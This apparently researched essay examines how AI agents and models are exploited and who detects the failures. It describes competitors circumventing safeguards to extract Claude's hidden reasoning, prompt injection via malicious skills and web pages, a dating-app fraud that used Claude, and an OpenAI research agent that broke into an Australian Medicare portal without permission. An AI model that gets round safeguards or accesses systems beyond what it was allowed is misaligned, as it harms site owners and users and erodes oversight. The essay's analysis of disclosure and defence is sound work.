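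Attackers may have had little to gain. Google notes that even when an attack got through, AI systems often failed to carry out malicious actions reliably, so a sophisticated attack was seldom worth the effort. It expects this to change as agents become more capable and attackers automate their own work. The scan therefore describes the public web in early 2026, before the release of that autumn's consumer shopping agents.

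These objections explain how advanced attacks could exist without Google finding them, but they aren't evidence that such attacks exist. For the open web, the best available record still supports the researchers' conclusion.

### Competitors that copy each other's models

AI developers describe other AI developers as opponents, and these are much better funded. *Distillation* means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic objects to competitors secretly distilling Claude.

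In February 2026, Anthropic attributed 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It identified the companies from internet addresses, account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and similar clues. It noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

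Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) accuses seven Chinese companies and gives figures for five of them. The figures for Moonshot and DeepSeek are much larger than in February.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million |
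| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor measure of intensity. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day and Moonshot about 250,000. The companies also used the exchanges for different purposes. Over one ten-day period, for example, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already copied. The other two companies are SenseTime, which Anthropic says bought other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax, which allegedly set up a resale service under another name to collect such conversations.

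Anthropic knew about Alibaba's campaign well before it ended. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a June letter in which Anthropic told US lawmakers about 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Even if the later count includes all of these, it also includes more than 120 million others. Either most of the traffic came after 5 June, or Anthropic later traced earlier exchanges it had missed. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

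### Twelve thousand ways to ask

A competitor can copy a model's ordinary answers without finding a flaw in the model, but it must find one to copy reasoning the owner has tried to protect. Models such as Claude work through a problem in text before they answer. This text is valuable for training, so Anthropic withholds the raw version and returns only a summary or a coded reference.

One company, which Anthropic doesn't name here, sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to find out how to get at the reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the company used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. At the peak rate of Alibaba's campaign, almost three million exchanges a day, 12,000 requests would take about six minutes.

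This is much stronger evidence that direct competitors look for weaknesses than the February volume figures were. But it doesn't show that competitors were faster than a red team, because Anthropic doesn't say whether its own testers already knew the techniques that worked.

Moonshot and DeepSeek both exploited another weakness by saving the coded reference from one conversation and getting Claude to turn it back into the full reasoning in a new one. They may have discovered this separately or learned it from a common source. Anthropic found that several of the companies used the same resellers, so methods could have spread that way.

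Anthropic could see these attempts because every request went through its own servers, but a single request often looked harmless. Any customer might send a prompt asking for careful data analysis with full reasoning. Anthropic recognised the campaigns when variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. The retailer in the earlier example sees only its own few negotiations, so it cannot detect such a pattern.

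Anthropic has continually repaired its defences. It now blocks requests that look like extraction and can demand proof of identity from suspicious accounts. With Claude Fable 5.1, it stopped new accounts from editing the earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to make Claude reveal its reasoning. As Anthropic added defences, the companies responded with new techniques.

Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up when Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff switched to an older Claude model and another American developer's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Stronger safeguards at one company can therefore send adversaries to another, which may not know why use of its models has increased.

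### What the accused companies replied

The companies have said little. TechInformed reported in February that none of the first three had responded publicly. In June, Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused three months later. Tian called distillation a widespread technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

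The dispute grew in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, a strong model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*, the White House's technology adviser accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation. Hours later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's answers. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw no evidence for the claim and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations.

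The Chinese Ministry of Commerce then defended the companies. Its *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) rejects the accusations as baseless and adds that many American companies distil Chinese models. That may be true, but it isn't evidence that the accusations are baseless. The ministry also argues that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for copying to explain them. MiniMax's switch within 24 hours weakens this argument, although collecting answers takes much less time than training a model on them.

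In September, OpenAI changed its position and accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). The claim now has a second source, but both sources compete with Moonshot.

Anthropic's evidence is in its own logs, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it sells a rival product and supports limits on exports of advanced chips to China. Its accounts are detailed enough that they seem unlikely to be wholly invented, but it is harder to tell whether Anthropic attributed each exchange to the right company.

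Uren explains why this is difficult. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so a grey market supplies it to students, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI companies, for 70% to 90% less than the official price. Some resellers recruit people in poor countries to pass identity checks in person. They keep prices low partly by selling records of their customers' conversations to model developers. One pool of accounts may therefore mix traffic from several companies and ordinary users. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi in accounts it had linked to Alibaba.

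### Harm to people who used the systems

Neither Microsoft nor Google documented a loss to any user, but Anthropic's September report describes people affected by live misuse, including Moonshot's own customers. Over ten days, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of their requests to Claude and, according to Anthropic, presented the answers as its own model Kimi's. One engineer's requests included working login details for several large Chinese companies. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers their data was going to a third party. The documented harm is exposed data, and there is no sign yet that anyone used it to steal money.

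A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which about three-quarters of the profiles were Claude posing as a person. The studio advertised the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude used more than 4,700 of these profiles to talk to at least 25,000 people. Once users ran out of their allowance, they had to buy coins in the app to keep talking. Anthropic doesn't estimate how much they spent.

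The studio misled Claude as well as its customers. Its instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and nothing in any single conversation revealed that the user was paying to meet a real person. In a few conversations, such as one where a user described a serious illness, Claude recognised possible harm in its written reasoning but stayed in character. A red team that tested one conversation at a time would probably have missed the fraud, because the deception depended on how the studio advertised and charged for the app.

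In the same report, an attacker who used Claude to break into companies and extort them also claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the victims. Someone who finds several flaws at a company can apparently report one and exploit another, so a higher bounty might not change their behaviour.

### Add-ons for agents

People can extend many agents with *skills*, which are packages of instructions and code for a particular kind of task. OpenClaw, free software that runs a personal agent on the user's own computer, has a public store for them. An attacker can upload a useful-looking skill to such a store and wait for people to install it, rather than send the agent a message it might reject.

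*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool from the Chinese company Tencent that inspects skills before use. It checks for tampering, unnecessary permissions and hidden instructions to the agent. Ordinary security scanners compare code with a list of known flaws, which works poorly when the danger is a persuasive sentence in plain English. The tool therefore uses a language model to read the package. That model is exposed to the same hidden instructions as the agent, so the tool treats everything in the package as untrusted.

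Operators of older add-on stores can remove malicious items once they notice them. Uren's newsletter reports that Microsoft removed 119 malicious extensions from its Edge browser store in mid-2026. More than 90 developer accounts had published them, but shared code and servers marked them as one operation. Their makers had hidden the harmful commands inside other data. As with distillation, the pattern across many accounts was easier to recognise than any single item. However, malicious skills that consist mainly of reworded text might have less in common than these conventional programs did.

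Checking an add-on once may not be enough either. The dating studio's developers had built a control into their apps that switched on only during Apple's or Google's review. A skill's author could similarly show the store a harmless version to approve and give users a different one.

Anthropic lists prompt injection against people's OpenClaw installations among the methods of opportunistic criminals, which is evidence that live attackers consider such agents worth attacking. Yang and colleagues' work on skills, by contrast, is organised testing, and a weakness that a scanner detects causes no loss until someone exploits it.

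### Shops that turn AI shoppers away

Some website owners have responded to the risks from agents by blocking them. In September 2026, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, from shopping on its site. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the site from the assistant, and that it cited security, privacy and transparency. Days later, TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

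Goswami's *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (2026) reports that Shopify, which provides the software for many independent online shops, gave Muse access. Retailers were still split in the holiday season. In November, Marketplace's *Some retailers try blocking agentic AI shoppers* (2026) reported that some accepted agents and others, including Amazon, blocked them.

Amazon's decision is weak evidence that Muse had a dangerous flaw, because Amazon would have a commercial reason to block even a perfectly secure agent. Bishop places the decision in a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer. If people shop through Muse, Meta decides which products they see first, and Amazon loses some of the influence it has through its own pages.

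Blocking AI agents from a shopping site prevents its sellers from exploiting them there, which also keeps sellers from revealing the agents' weaknesses. Most live testing will happen at the shops that admit agents. Most of these shops are much smaller than Amazon and have fewer people to investigate anything odd.

These shops can learn to influence agents without meaning any harm. Online sellers routinely test two versions of a product page and keep the one that sells more. If an agent has a habit like the preference for first offers in Microsoft's simulated market, this testing will gradually lead sellers to pages that exploit it.

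How soon this happens depends on traffic. Suppose a new description raises the share of agent visits that end in a purchase from 2% to 3%. The seller needs about 3,800 visits to each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With ten agent visits a day, the test would take about two years, and the agent's owner would have replaced the model by then. With 1,000 a day, it would take eight days.

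Traffic from shopping agents seems to be growing fast enough to matter. Angelo (2026), in *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season*, reports that Cheq, a company that verifies shopping agents, recorded a hundredfold increase in their visits over 45 days after the release of Muse and similar products. Cheq profits from concern about agents, and the increase began from very little, since agents still made up a small fraction of visitors afterward. But with a hundred times the traffic, a seller who would have needed two years to find an agent's weakness would need only about eight days.

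## Who sees the failures

A seller who tests versions of a product page may uncover a weakness in a shopping agent but learn only that sales have gone up. Whether anyone recognises the weakness depends on who holds which records.

Suppose a shopper on an online marketplace uses a purchasing agent that a technology company runs. A seller's agent gets it to pay higher prices by inventing deadlines.

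| Observer | What they can observe | What they usually can't |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiter (the seller) | Its own messages, the price each one led to, and whether the deadlines were real | The purchasing agent's instructions, and whether its owner has noticed anything |
| Owner (the technology company) | Its agent's side of every negotiation, with all sellers | The seller's notes, and the lowest price it would have accepted |
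| Platform (the marketplace) | Messages and prices across many buyers and sellers | Either agent's private instructions, and deals made elsewhere |
| User (the shopper) | The item and the final price | What a better agent would have paid |
| Regulator | Complaints, compulsory reports, and records it demands in an investigation | Losses that nobody has noticed or reported |
| Outside researchers | Public data and the results of their own tests | Private negotiations and company logs |

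The seller is in the best position to see the trick, but if its software chose the wording automatically, its employees may not know about it. The shopper is unlikely to complain, since participants in Anthropic's office marketplace didn't seem to notice when they got worse deals.

The owner could check whether its agent pays more when a seller mentions a deadline. A higher average wouldn't prove much, because goods with real deadlines may also be scarcer. A better test would be to remove deadlines from a random half of the messages before the agent reads them, then compare prices. The marketplace could look for sellers whose offers "end at five" but are still available at the same price at six. Both checks take little effort, but someone has to suspect that deadlines affect the agent before thinking to run them.

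Outsiders can do this work only where the records are open, as they are on a public blockchain. Most business negotiations are private.

### How long software flaws stay secret

Computer security has the best measurements of how long people exploit flaws in secret. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, used records from 11 million computers running Symantec security software. For each flaw they studied, which had since become public, they identified the malicious files that exploited it and searched for the earliest date any of those files appeared on one of the computers. If that date came before the flaw became public, attackers had been exploiting the flaw in secret.

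They found 18 such flaws, including 11 whose early attacks nobody had known about. The secret attacks lasted from 19 days to 30 months, with a median of eight months and an average of 312 days. Most hit only a few computers, which probably helped keep them secret. The true durations may be longer, because an attack could have started on a computer outside the sample, and the study couldn't include flaws that were still secret.

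The 312 days run from a flaw's first exploitation to when it became public, so they don't show when the software's maker noticed it. Bilge and Dumitras write that it is generally impossible to determine whether the maker or the criminals discovered a flaw first. So even a record this large can't show whether attackers find flaws before organised testers do.

Publicizing a flaw also had a downside, because the number of attacks using it then grew by a factor of between two and 100,000. Up-to-date antivirus software could usually detect the later attacks, but many computers had no patch yet.

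In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied data that RAND, an American research organisation, had obtained on more than 200 exploits held by a private group between 2002 and 2016. All were for *zero-days*, flaws for which the maker has released no fix. More than half were still publicly unknown when the data ended.

The group typically took 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit. Counting from the discovery of the flaw, an exploit then had an average life of 6.9 years before the public learned of it. A quarter lasted less than about 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5. (The report's summary also says that any given exploit will probably live between 5.39 and 8.84 years. This can't be right if half of them fall outside the range from 1.5 to 9.5, so the narrower range must describe the uncertainty in the average.)

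This average is about eight times the 312 days, but the two studies measured different things. Bilge and Dumitras counted only attacks that had already come to light, and measured from the first attack. Ablon and Bogart measured from discovery and used survival statistics, which account for exploits that are still secret. The exploits they studied also belonged to people with a professional interest in keeping them secret. The exploits that the group had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, perhaps because more people knew about them.

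In the median year, other people found and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws the group was still keeping secret. The figure was 0.87% over 90 days and 40% over the full 14 years. The yearly figure looks low for flaws with an average life of 6.9 years, since a constant risk of exposure would reveal about 13% of them each year. But the rate varied a good deal between years, and a median gives little weight to the years when many flaws were disclosed at once.

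All these rates leave out anyone who found the same flaw and also kept quiet. Ablon and Bogart suggest that disclosure was rare partly because private exploit developers and public bug hunters look for different flaws with different methods. An owner whose red team works like everyone else's may therefore be unlikely to find the flaw a rival is using.

### What may differ for AI agents

An average life of 6.9 years is longer than companies have been selling agents built on language models. Weaknesses in these agents may not last as long, because some will disappear when owners replace the underlying models. Ablon and Bogart describe how programmers accidentally removed some software flaws when they rewrote the code for other reasons. If the next version of a purchasing agent happens to ignore deadlines, the seller's trick stops working and nobody else ever learns that it worked. But attacks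 often transfer from one model to another, so a weakness may survive several replacements.

Rediscovery is probably more common too. Making up a deadline doesn't take 22 days of programming, and two Norwegian day traders who had never met found the same fault in a pricing robot within weeks. AI tools have also helped double the number of software flaws people report each year, so the rediscovery rates from 2002 to 2016 are likely too low even for conventional software.

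Identifying past attacks may be harder, however. Bilge and Dumitras could date the first attacks because a malicious file has a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents, which a program can search for in old records. A manipulative sentence has no such fingerprint because the next attacker can reword it. To date the first exploitation, an owner would need to have kept full transcripts and have a program that could recognise the trick in any wording.

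### The Medicare portal breach

OpenAI ran a search of this kind in 2026 and found that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then it turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without a password.

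| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials have been told | 92 |
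| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology | 101 |

OpenAI's review covered billions of training and evaluation runs, which may explain much of the first 54 days. It doesn't explain the next 29, when the security team had recorded the incident but had not told Services Australia. OpenAI then emailed an inbox for tips from the public, where the message sat for a day and a half. The agency seems to have learned of the break-in only from this email. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

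According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the access happened "during internal training and evaluation", so this wasn't commercial rivalry. OpenAI had nothing to gain from a hole in a statistics portal, though it did have a reputation to protect. The breach is a useful comparison because conditions for disclosure were fairly good. OpenAI, which owned the intruding agent, had complete logs and a security team, and the victim still waited 83 days for an email.

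### Why a rival stays silent

A rival that was making money from the flaw might never have reported it. Buyers also pay sellers to keep flaws secret. Bilge and Dumitras reported that new flaws sold for between $5,000 and $250,000, and that for the most popular software the price depended partly on how long the flaw stayed secret. Programmes that bought exploits to build defences against them paid up to $10,000.

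Contracts discourage people who want to report failures. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) explains that online platforms' terms of service routinely prohibit activities that research on them requires. US courts that narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main anti-hacking law, pointed out that platforms could still sue for breach of these terms. A platform can also close a researcher's account. In the best-known example, Laura Edelson and colleagues at New York University lost their accounts after gathering data on how Meta handled political advertising in 2020 and 2021. Researchers have few ways to fight a suspension because nobody has much right to be on a platform.

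The threat of a lawsuit may be weaker than it looks, since a platform may be able to recover almost no damages. But a supplier depends on its marketplace or customer account much more than a researcher does, and it could lose a whole sales channel by admitting that it had experimented on someone's agent.

Criminal law has become less of an obstacle for researchers. According to CyberScoop, the US Department of Justice said it would stop charging good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Four years later, the bug bounty company HackerOne started the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, through which companies can offer similar protection to people who study flaws in AI systems.

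*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes legal safe harbours for researchers who disclose their findings responsibly and do not take or misuse sensitive information. In a dispute, the researcher would have to show that they had met these conditions. AI companies can already publish permission to test their systems and promise not to retaliate, without waiting for legislation.

These protections suit someone who tests a system and reports the result. They would do little for a seller that overcharged an agent for months before disclosing the flaw. A safe harbour that covered such a seller would have to forgive its earlier gains, and then every exploiter could use a flaw until it was no longer profitable and only then report it. A rival's own employees are probably the most likely to reveal its exploits, because they may know about them without profiting from them.

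### Where a report would go

Even if one of the seller's employees wants to report the weakness, they may not be able to do so anonymously. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws and incidents, run by AI developers, security agencies and incident databases, and only three let a reporter stay anonymous. The forms ranged from seven questions to 53. Many AI researchers the team spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

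The employee might also find that no form covers the weakness. Of the four developers' forms in the survey, three accept only vulnerabilities and the fourth accepts safety incidents. An agent that pays too much when a seller is in a hurry may not count as either. Reports made through these forms also go to the model's developer, while the technology company that built the purchasing agent may have no form.

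Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that AI developers share the reports they receive with competitors, even when the competitors' models could well have the same flaw. They think competition discourages sharing. Anyone who wants every affected company to know about a flaw must therefore fill in a separate form for each.

Their remedy is FLARE-AI, a single form that is free to use and has six required questions. It accepts any kind of flaw, whether or not it has caused harm. Early in the form, the reporter says whether the flaw has harmed anyone and whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and then sees only the questions that are relevant. The reporter can download the finished report or send it to several developers, agencies and databases at once, in a format their software can read. Several organisations, including some that coordinate security reports, have committed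 to receiving reports this way.

The team tested prototypes with security researchers, who used them to report real flaws they had already found. It has not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. The team acknowledges that spreading news of unrepaired flaws could help attackers, which is one reason FLARE-AI stores nothing by default and lets reporters choose who receives their reports. It also acknowledges that small developers may struggle to connect their systems to FLARE-AI, and that people disagree about what counts as a flaw, so any list of categories favours someone's view of how AI should behave.

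This last point matters for bargaining, where giving in to pressure can be mistaken for politeness. FLARE-AI would at least accept a report of this. But the form makes reporting easier for people who already want to do it, and a rival that benefits from keeping failures quiet still has no new reason to report them.

### What companies must report

A legal duty could change that, and the Medicare breach has made one more likely in Australia. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the plan the government announced on 10 November. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties" on AI companies that don't notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents, or that refuse independent checks of their models. The government expects to introduce legislation in 2027. Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of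 Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had already told a parliamentary inquiry that the company would support compulsory reporting of similar incidents.

As announced, the duty would clearly fit a case like the Medicare breach, in which an agent got into a server without permission. It would probably not apply to the seller's invented deadlines, because the seller's agent never entered anyone's computer and the purchasing agent had authority to pay the price it agreed to. A government review also suggested a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models' harmful conduct. Even if lying about a deadline counted as harmful conduct, this offence would apply to the model's developer, not the seller that profited.

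The European Union's AI Act also requires incident reports, but Longpre and colleagues describe this duty as applying to high-risk AI systems. A loss in a negotiation would therefore have to involve such a system before it might have to be reported. It would also have to count as an "incident", which depends on the definition. Longpre and colleagues define an incident as a real event that has led to harm, loss or a breach of policy, which would include an overpayment. A definition limited to security breaches or physical harm would exclude it.

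Even the widest reporting duty fails if the company that has to report doesn't know about the loss. The retailer in the earlier example could honestly tell a regulator that it had nothing to report. The supplier has the best information, but if the duty fell on suppliers, someone would have to decide when a successful bargaining tactic becomes an incident, so that companies wouldn't have to report every success of their sales agents.

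In the trading cases, the exchanges' own software flagged the suspicious orders, so exposure didn't depend on the traders who lost money. A marketplace for agents could similarly watch for deadlines that sellers repeatedly ignore. This would work only for trade that passes through a marketplace, not when two companies' agents negotiate by email.

### An incident record checked against its source

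Reports and news stories eventually reach public incident databases, which researchers and officials may use to judge how common a problem is. In the database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the entry on the "Summarize with AI" buttons, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, lists more than 50 companies in 14 industries. Microsoft had counted more than 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The entry apparently gives the number of prompts as the number of companies, which overstates the number of companies by at least 60%.

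A label marks the entry's summary as AI-generated, and a notice warns readers not to treat the monitor's information as the OECD's official view. But someone who counts entries or copies figures into a spreadsheet could easily lose both warnings.

The entry's classification is also doubtful. It classifies the case as an incident rather than a *hazard*, a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, on the grounds that harm had already occurred. As evidence, it cites Microsoft's tracking of real attempts, but Microsoft documented no harm from them. The case might still qualify as an incident under Longpre and colleagues' definition because it involved a breach of policy, but the entry doesn't rely on that argument.

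One faulty entry can't show how often the monitor is wrong. Anyone could correct this one in a few minutes because Microsoft had published its count. Missing entries are harder to correct because the monitor draws on published articles. If neither company recognised a loss, or one of them kept it to itself, the monitor would have nothing to record.

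## Who bears the losses

Someone bears the loss even when nobody reports it. In the Oslo case, Timber Hill bore it because its pricing robot traded with the firm's own funds. When a shopper's purchasing agent overpays, the shopper loses the money, and the technology company that runs the agent may lose nothing. In the 3ve case, the infected computers that loaded advertisements belonged to bystanders.

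The money an exploiter takes is only part of the cost. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) separates direct costs, indirect costs and the cost of defence. The table applies a similar division to a purchasing agent that a dishonest shop has learned to trick.

| Who pays | Money taken | Other losses | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the agent | Any refunds it makes | Customers who stop using the agent | Testing, monitoring and repairs |
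| Customer | The overpayment, unless someone refunds it | Time spent on complaints | Checking the agent's purchases |
| Bystander, such as an honest shop | Usually none | Sales that go to the dishonest shop | Extra checks to prove its offers are genuine |

*Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, a 2019 update by Anderson and eight other researchers, estimated what various crimes cost a typical citizen each year. Tax and welfare fraud, old crimes that people now commit by computer, cost a few hundred dollars or euros. Payment fraud and similar offences, which computers have completely changed, cost tens of dollars. Crimes that exist only because of computers cost tens of cents. Defence against the last two groups cost tens of dollars.

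The same defence spending also protects against payment fraud, which costs roughly as much, and both kinds of crime would presumably cost more without it. The last two figures therefore don't show that people spend 100 times too much on defence. The estimates are also rough. Clayton (2020), one of the researchers, put defence spending in the 2012 study at about $100 per person. The 2019 study still recommends spending less on precautions such as antivirus software and more on responding to crime, particularly prosecuting people who run infrastructure for other criminals.

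People can also spend too little on defence when it mainly benefits others. Anderson thought a computer user might pay $100 to protect their own machine but not even $1 to stop criminals using it to attack Amazon. Car owners face a similar choice with Lojack, an anti-theft system. *Information Security Economics* describes research finding that once enough owners in a city had installed it, dealing in stolen cars became too risky and theft plummeted, which also benefited owners who hadn't paid for it.

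### Why spam costs so much more than it earns

Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Spam therefore cost other people about $100 for every dollar it brought in, a ratio Rao and Reiley call the "externality ratio."

The cost estimate includes the time people spend on spam, the extra servers that mail companies need and the price of filtering services. Hern (2012), in *The economics of spam*, quotes the article as saying that mail companies need more than five times as much server capacity because of spam. According to Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), the daily cost to users is the number of spam emails that get past filters each day multiplied by the cost of each. Digitopoly puts the number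 of emails at 900,000, which is almost certainly too low, because each would have to cost about $30 for users to bear half of the $20 billion. With 900 million emails a day, the cost of each would be a more plausible three cents.

The revenue estimate relies on work by computer scientists who infiltrated spam networks, as Kanich and colleagues did with Storm, and it is also uncertain. Digitopoly puts spammers' gains at around $300 million, which would reduce the ratio to about 67. But Rao and Reiley's abstract compares American costs with worldwide revenue, so the ratio would be higher if it included costs in other countries. Hern, however, quotes the article as giving the $20 billion as a worldwide total, which would remove this mismatch. Spammers also had expenses, so the ratio of costs to their profits must be higher than the ratio to their revenue.

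Anderson (2012), in *Security Economics*, reaches a similar ratio from much smaller figures. The Rustock network sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010 and earned its operators about $3.5 million. Fighting spam cost about $1 billion worldwide, so Rustock's share was about $333 million, or $95 for every dollar earned. If all spammers had earned at Rustock's rate, their total would have been about $10 million. Both that total and Anderson's cost figure are one-twentieth of Rao and Reiley's.

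The ratio is high because unsuccessful attempts take time or money from the victims but earn the spammer nothing. The Storm researchers observed 348 million pharmacy messages that led to $2,732 in sales. If only one message in 100 reached a person, who took three seconds to delete it, recipients would lose 2,900 hours. At $20 an hour, that time would be worth $58,000, or 21 times the sales. Filters and servers would add to the cost.

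Exploiting a bargaining agent is different, because most of what the retailer loses goes to the supplier. If the retailer overpays by €10,000 a week, the supplier gains about that much, so the ratio of losses to gains is close to one. But the ratio could rise quickly once other companies hear about the trick. If 1,000 retailers that have never dealt with this supplier each spend €500 a week checking for false deadlines, together they spend 50 times what the supplier gains.

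Anderson wanted to fight spam by arresting more of the people behind it, since a small number of gangs ran many of the scams. He complained that the police got only £20 million of the extra £650 million the British government had set aside for cybersecurity from 2011 to 2015. Arrests would do much less about thousands of ordinary suppliers that bargain a little dishonestly.

### Who had to prove a disputed withdrawal

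Owners have more reason to repair a weakness if they have to pay for its consequences. The best-known evidence comes from "phantom withdrawals", cash-machine withdrawals that customers said they hadn't made. Banks in the United States and Britain faced the same complaints under different rules.

Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security* (1994) describes the American case of Dorothy Judd, who denied making several withdrawals that Citibank had charged to her account. The bank argued that its systems were infallible. The judge rejected this because it placed "an unmeetable burden of proof" on Judd. US banks later had to refund a disputed electronic payment within 30 days unless they could prove the customer was attempting fraud.

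According to Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), false claims cost the average US bank only about $15,000 a year, although British bankers predicted that such a rule would bring a flood of them.

When customers complained, British banks told them that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them. One policeman came home from holiday to find six withdrawals, totalling £460, that he didn't recall making. He complained, and the bank had him prosecuted for attempted deception. The trial revealed that the bank had another 150 to 200 disputed transactions and had investigated none of them. The court convicted him, though he later won an appeal.

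In 1992, hundreds of customers jointly sued British banks and building societies. That June, a government minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million daily cash-machine transactions. Under pressure from the lawsuit, the admitted rate rose in stages to one in 34,000, about 44 times as high. Anderson's guess was one in 10,000.

Anderson later wrote that banks in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, where customers had to prove the bank wrong, became careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. US banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security. This puzzled him, because he expected the banks that paid for fraud to spend more on preventing it.

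He had first suggested that British banks were buying protection against their customers' claims. Many had installed special hardware to guard PINs, which they could point to in court. US banks couldn't use it to avoid refunds, so they generally saw no reason to buy it. The economist Hal Varian later offered another explanation, *moral hazard*, meaning that people take less care when someone else pays for their mistakes. Bank staff had little reason to be careful when they knew that nobody would believe the customers. The two explanations are compatible, and in both the liability rule causes the difference.

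The difference between countries may have other causes. Anderson noted that organised criminals in many countries ignored cash machines for years and that losses rose dramatically once they became interested, so timing may explain some of it. US banks in high-risk cities also installed cameras, although the refund rule gave them a reason to do so. British fraud figures were unreliable because banks turned away complaints and kept no central record of them. Anderson also advised the customers in the lawsuit as an expert. *Information Security Economics* is more cautious than his 2001 paper and says only that moral hazard "may have been" the reason.

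A comparison of so few countries can't prove how much fraud the rules caused. The evidence that liability affected what banks investigated is better, since British banks admitted to far more errors once they had to defend their claims in court.

### When an AI agent makes the purchase

When someone tricks an AI agent into buying something, rules written mostly for human buyers decide who bears the loss. They work best if a criminal steals card details through the agent and uses them elsewhere, because the customer never authorised that payment. They work less well if the agent pays a dishonest shop. Under US rules for payments from bank accounts, a payment generally counts as authorised if the customer gave the payer access to the account and hasn't told the bank that the payer is no longer authorised. It's unclear how this applies when the payer is a program.

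Visa and Mastercard introduced programmes for agent payments in 2025. Both give the agent a digital token in place of the card number and let customers limit what the agent spends. The networks' ordinary dispute rules also let customers reverse payments for goods that never arrive or don't match their description. But if an agent pays €80 for perfectly good €60 glasses because the shop invented a deadline, the customer will probably bear the €20 loss.

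A token and a record of the customer's limits make it easier to prove what the agent was allowed to do. They could also help a bank or shop reject a complaint, as British banks did with their PIN hardware. But an agent that stays within its limits may still have obeyed instructions hidden in a web page.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product and covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm, such as injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. The directive doesn't cover an overpayment, but a family may have a claim if planted text gets an agent to delete their photographs. The manufacturer remains liable for a defect even if an outsider exploited it.

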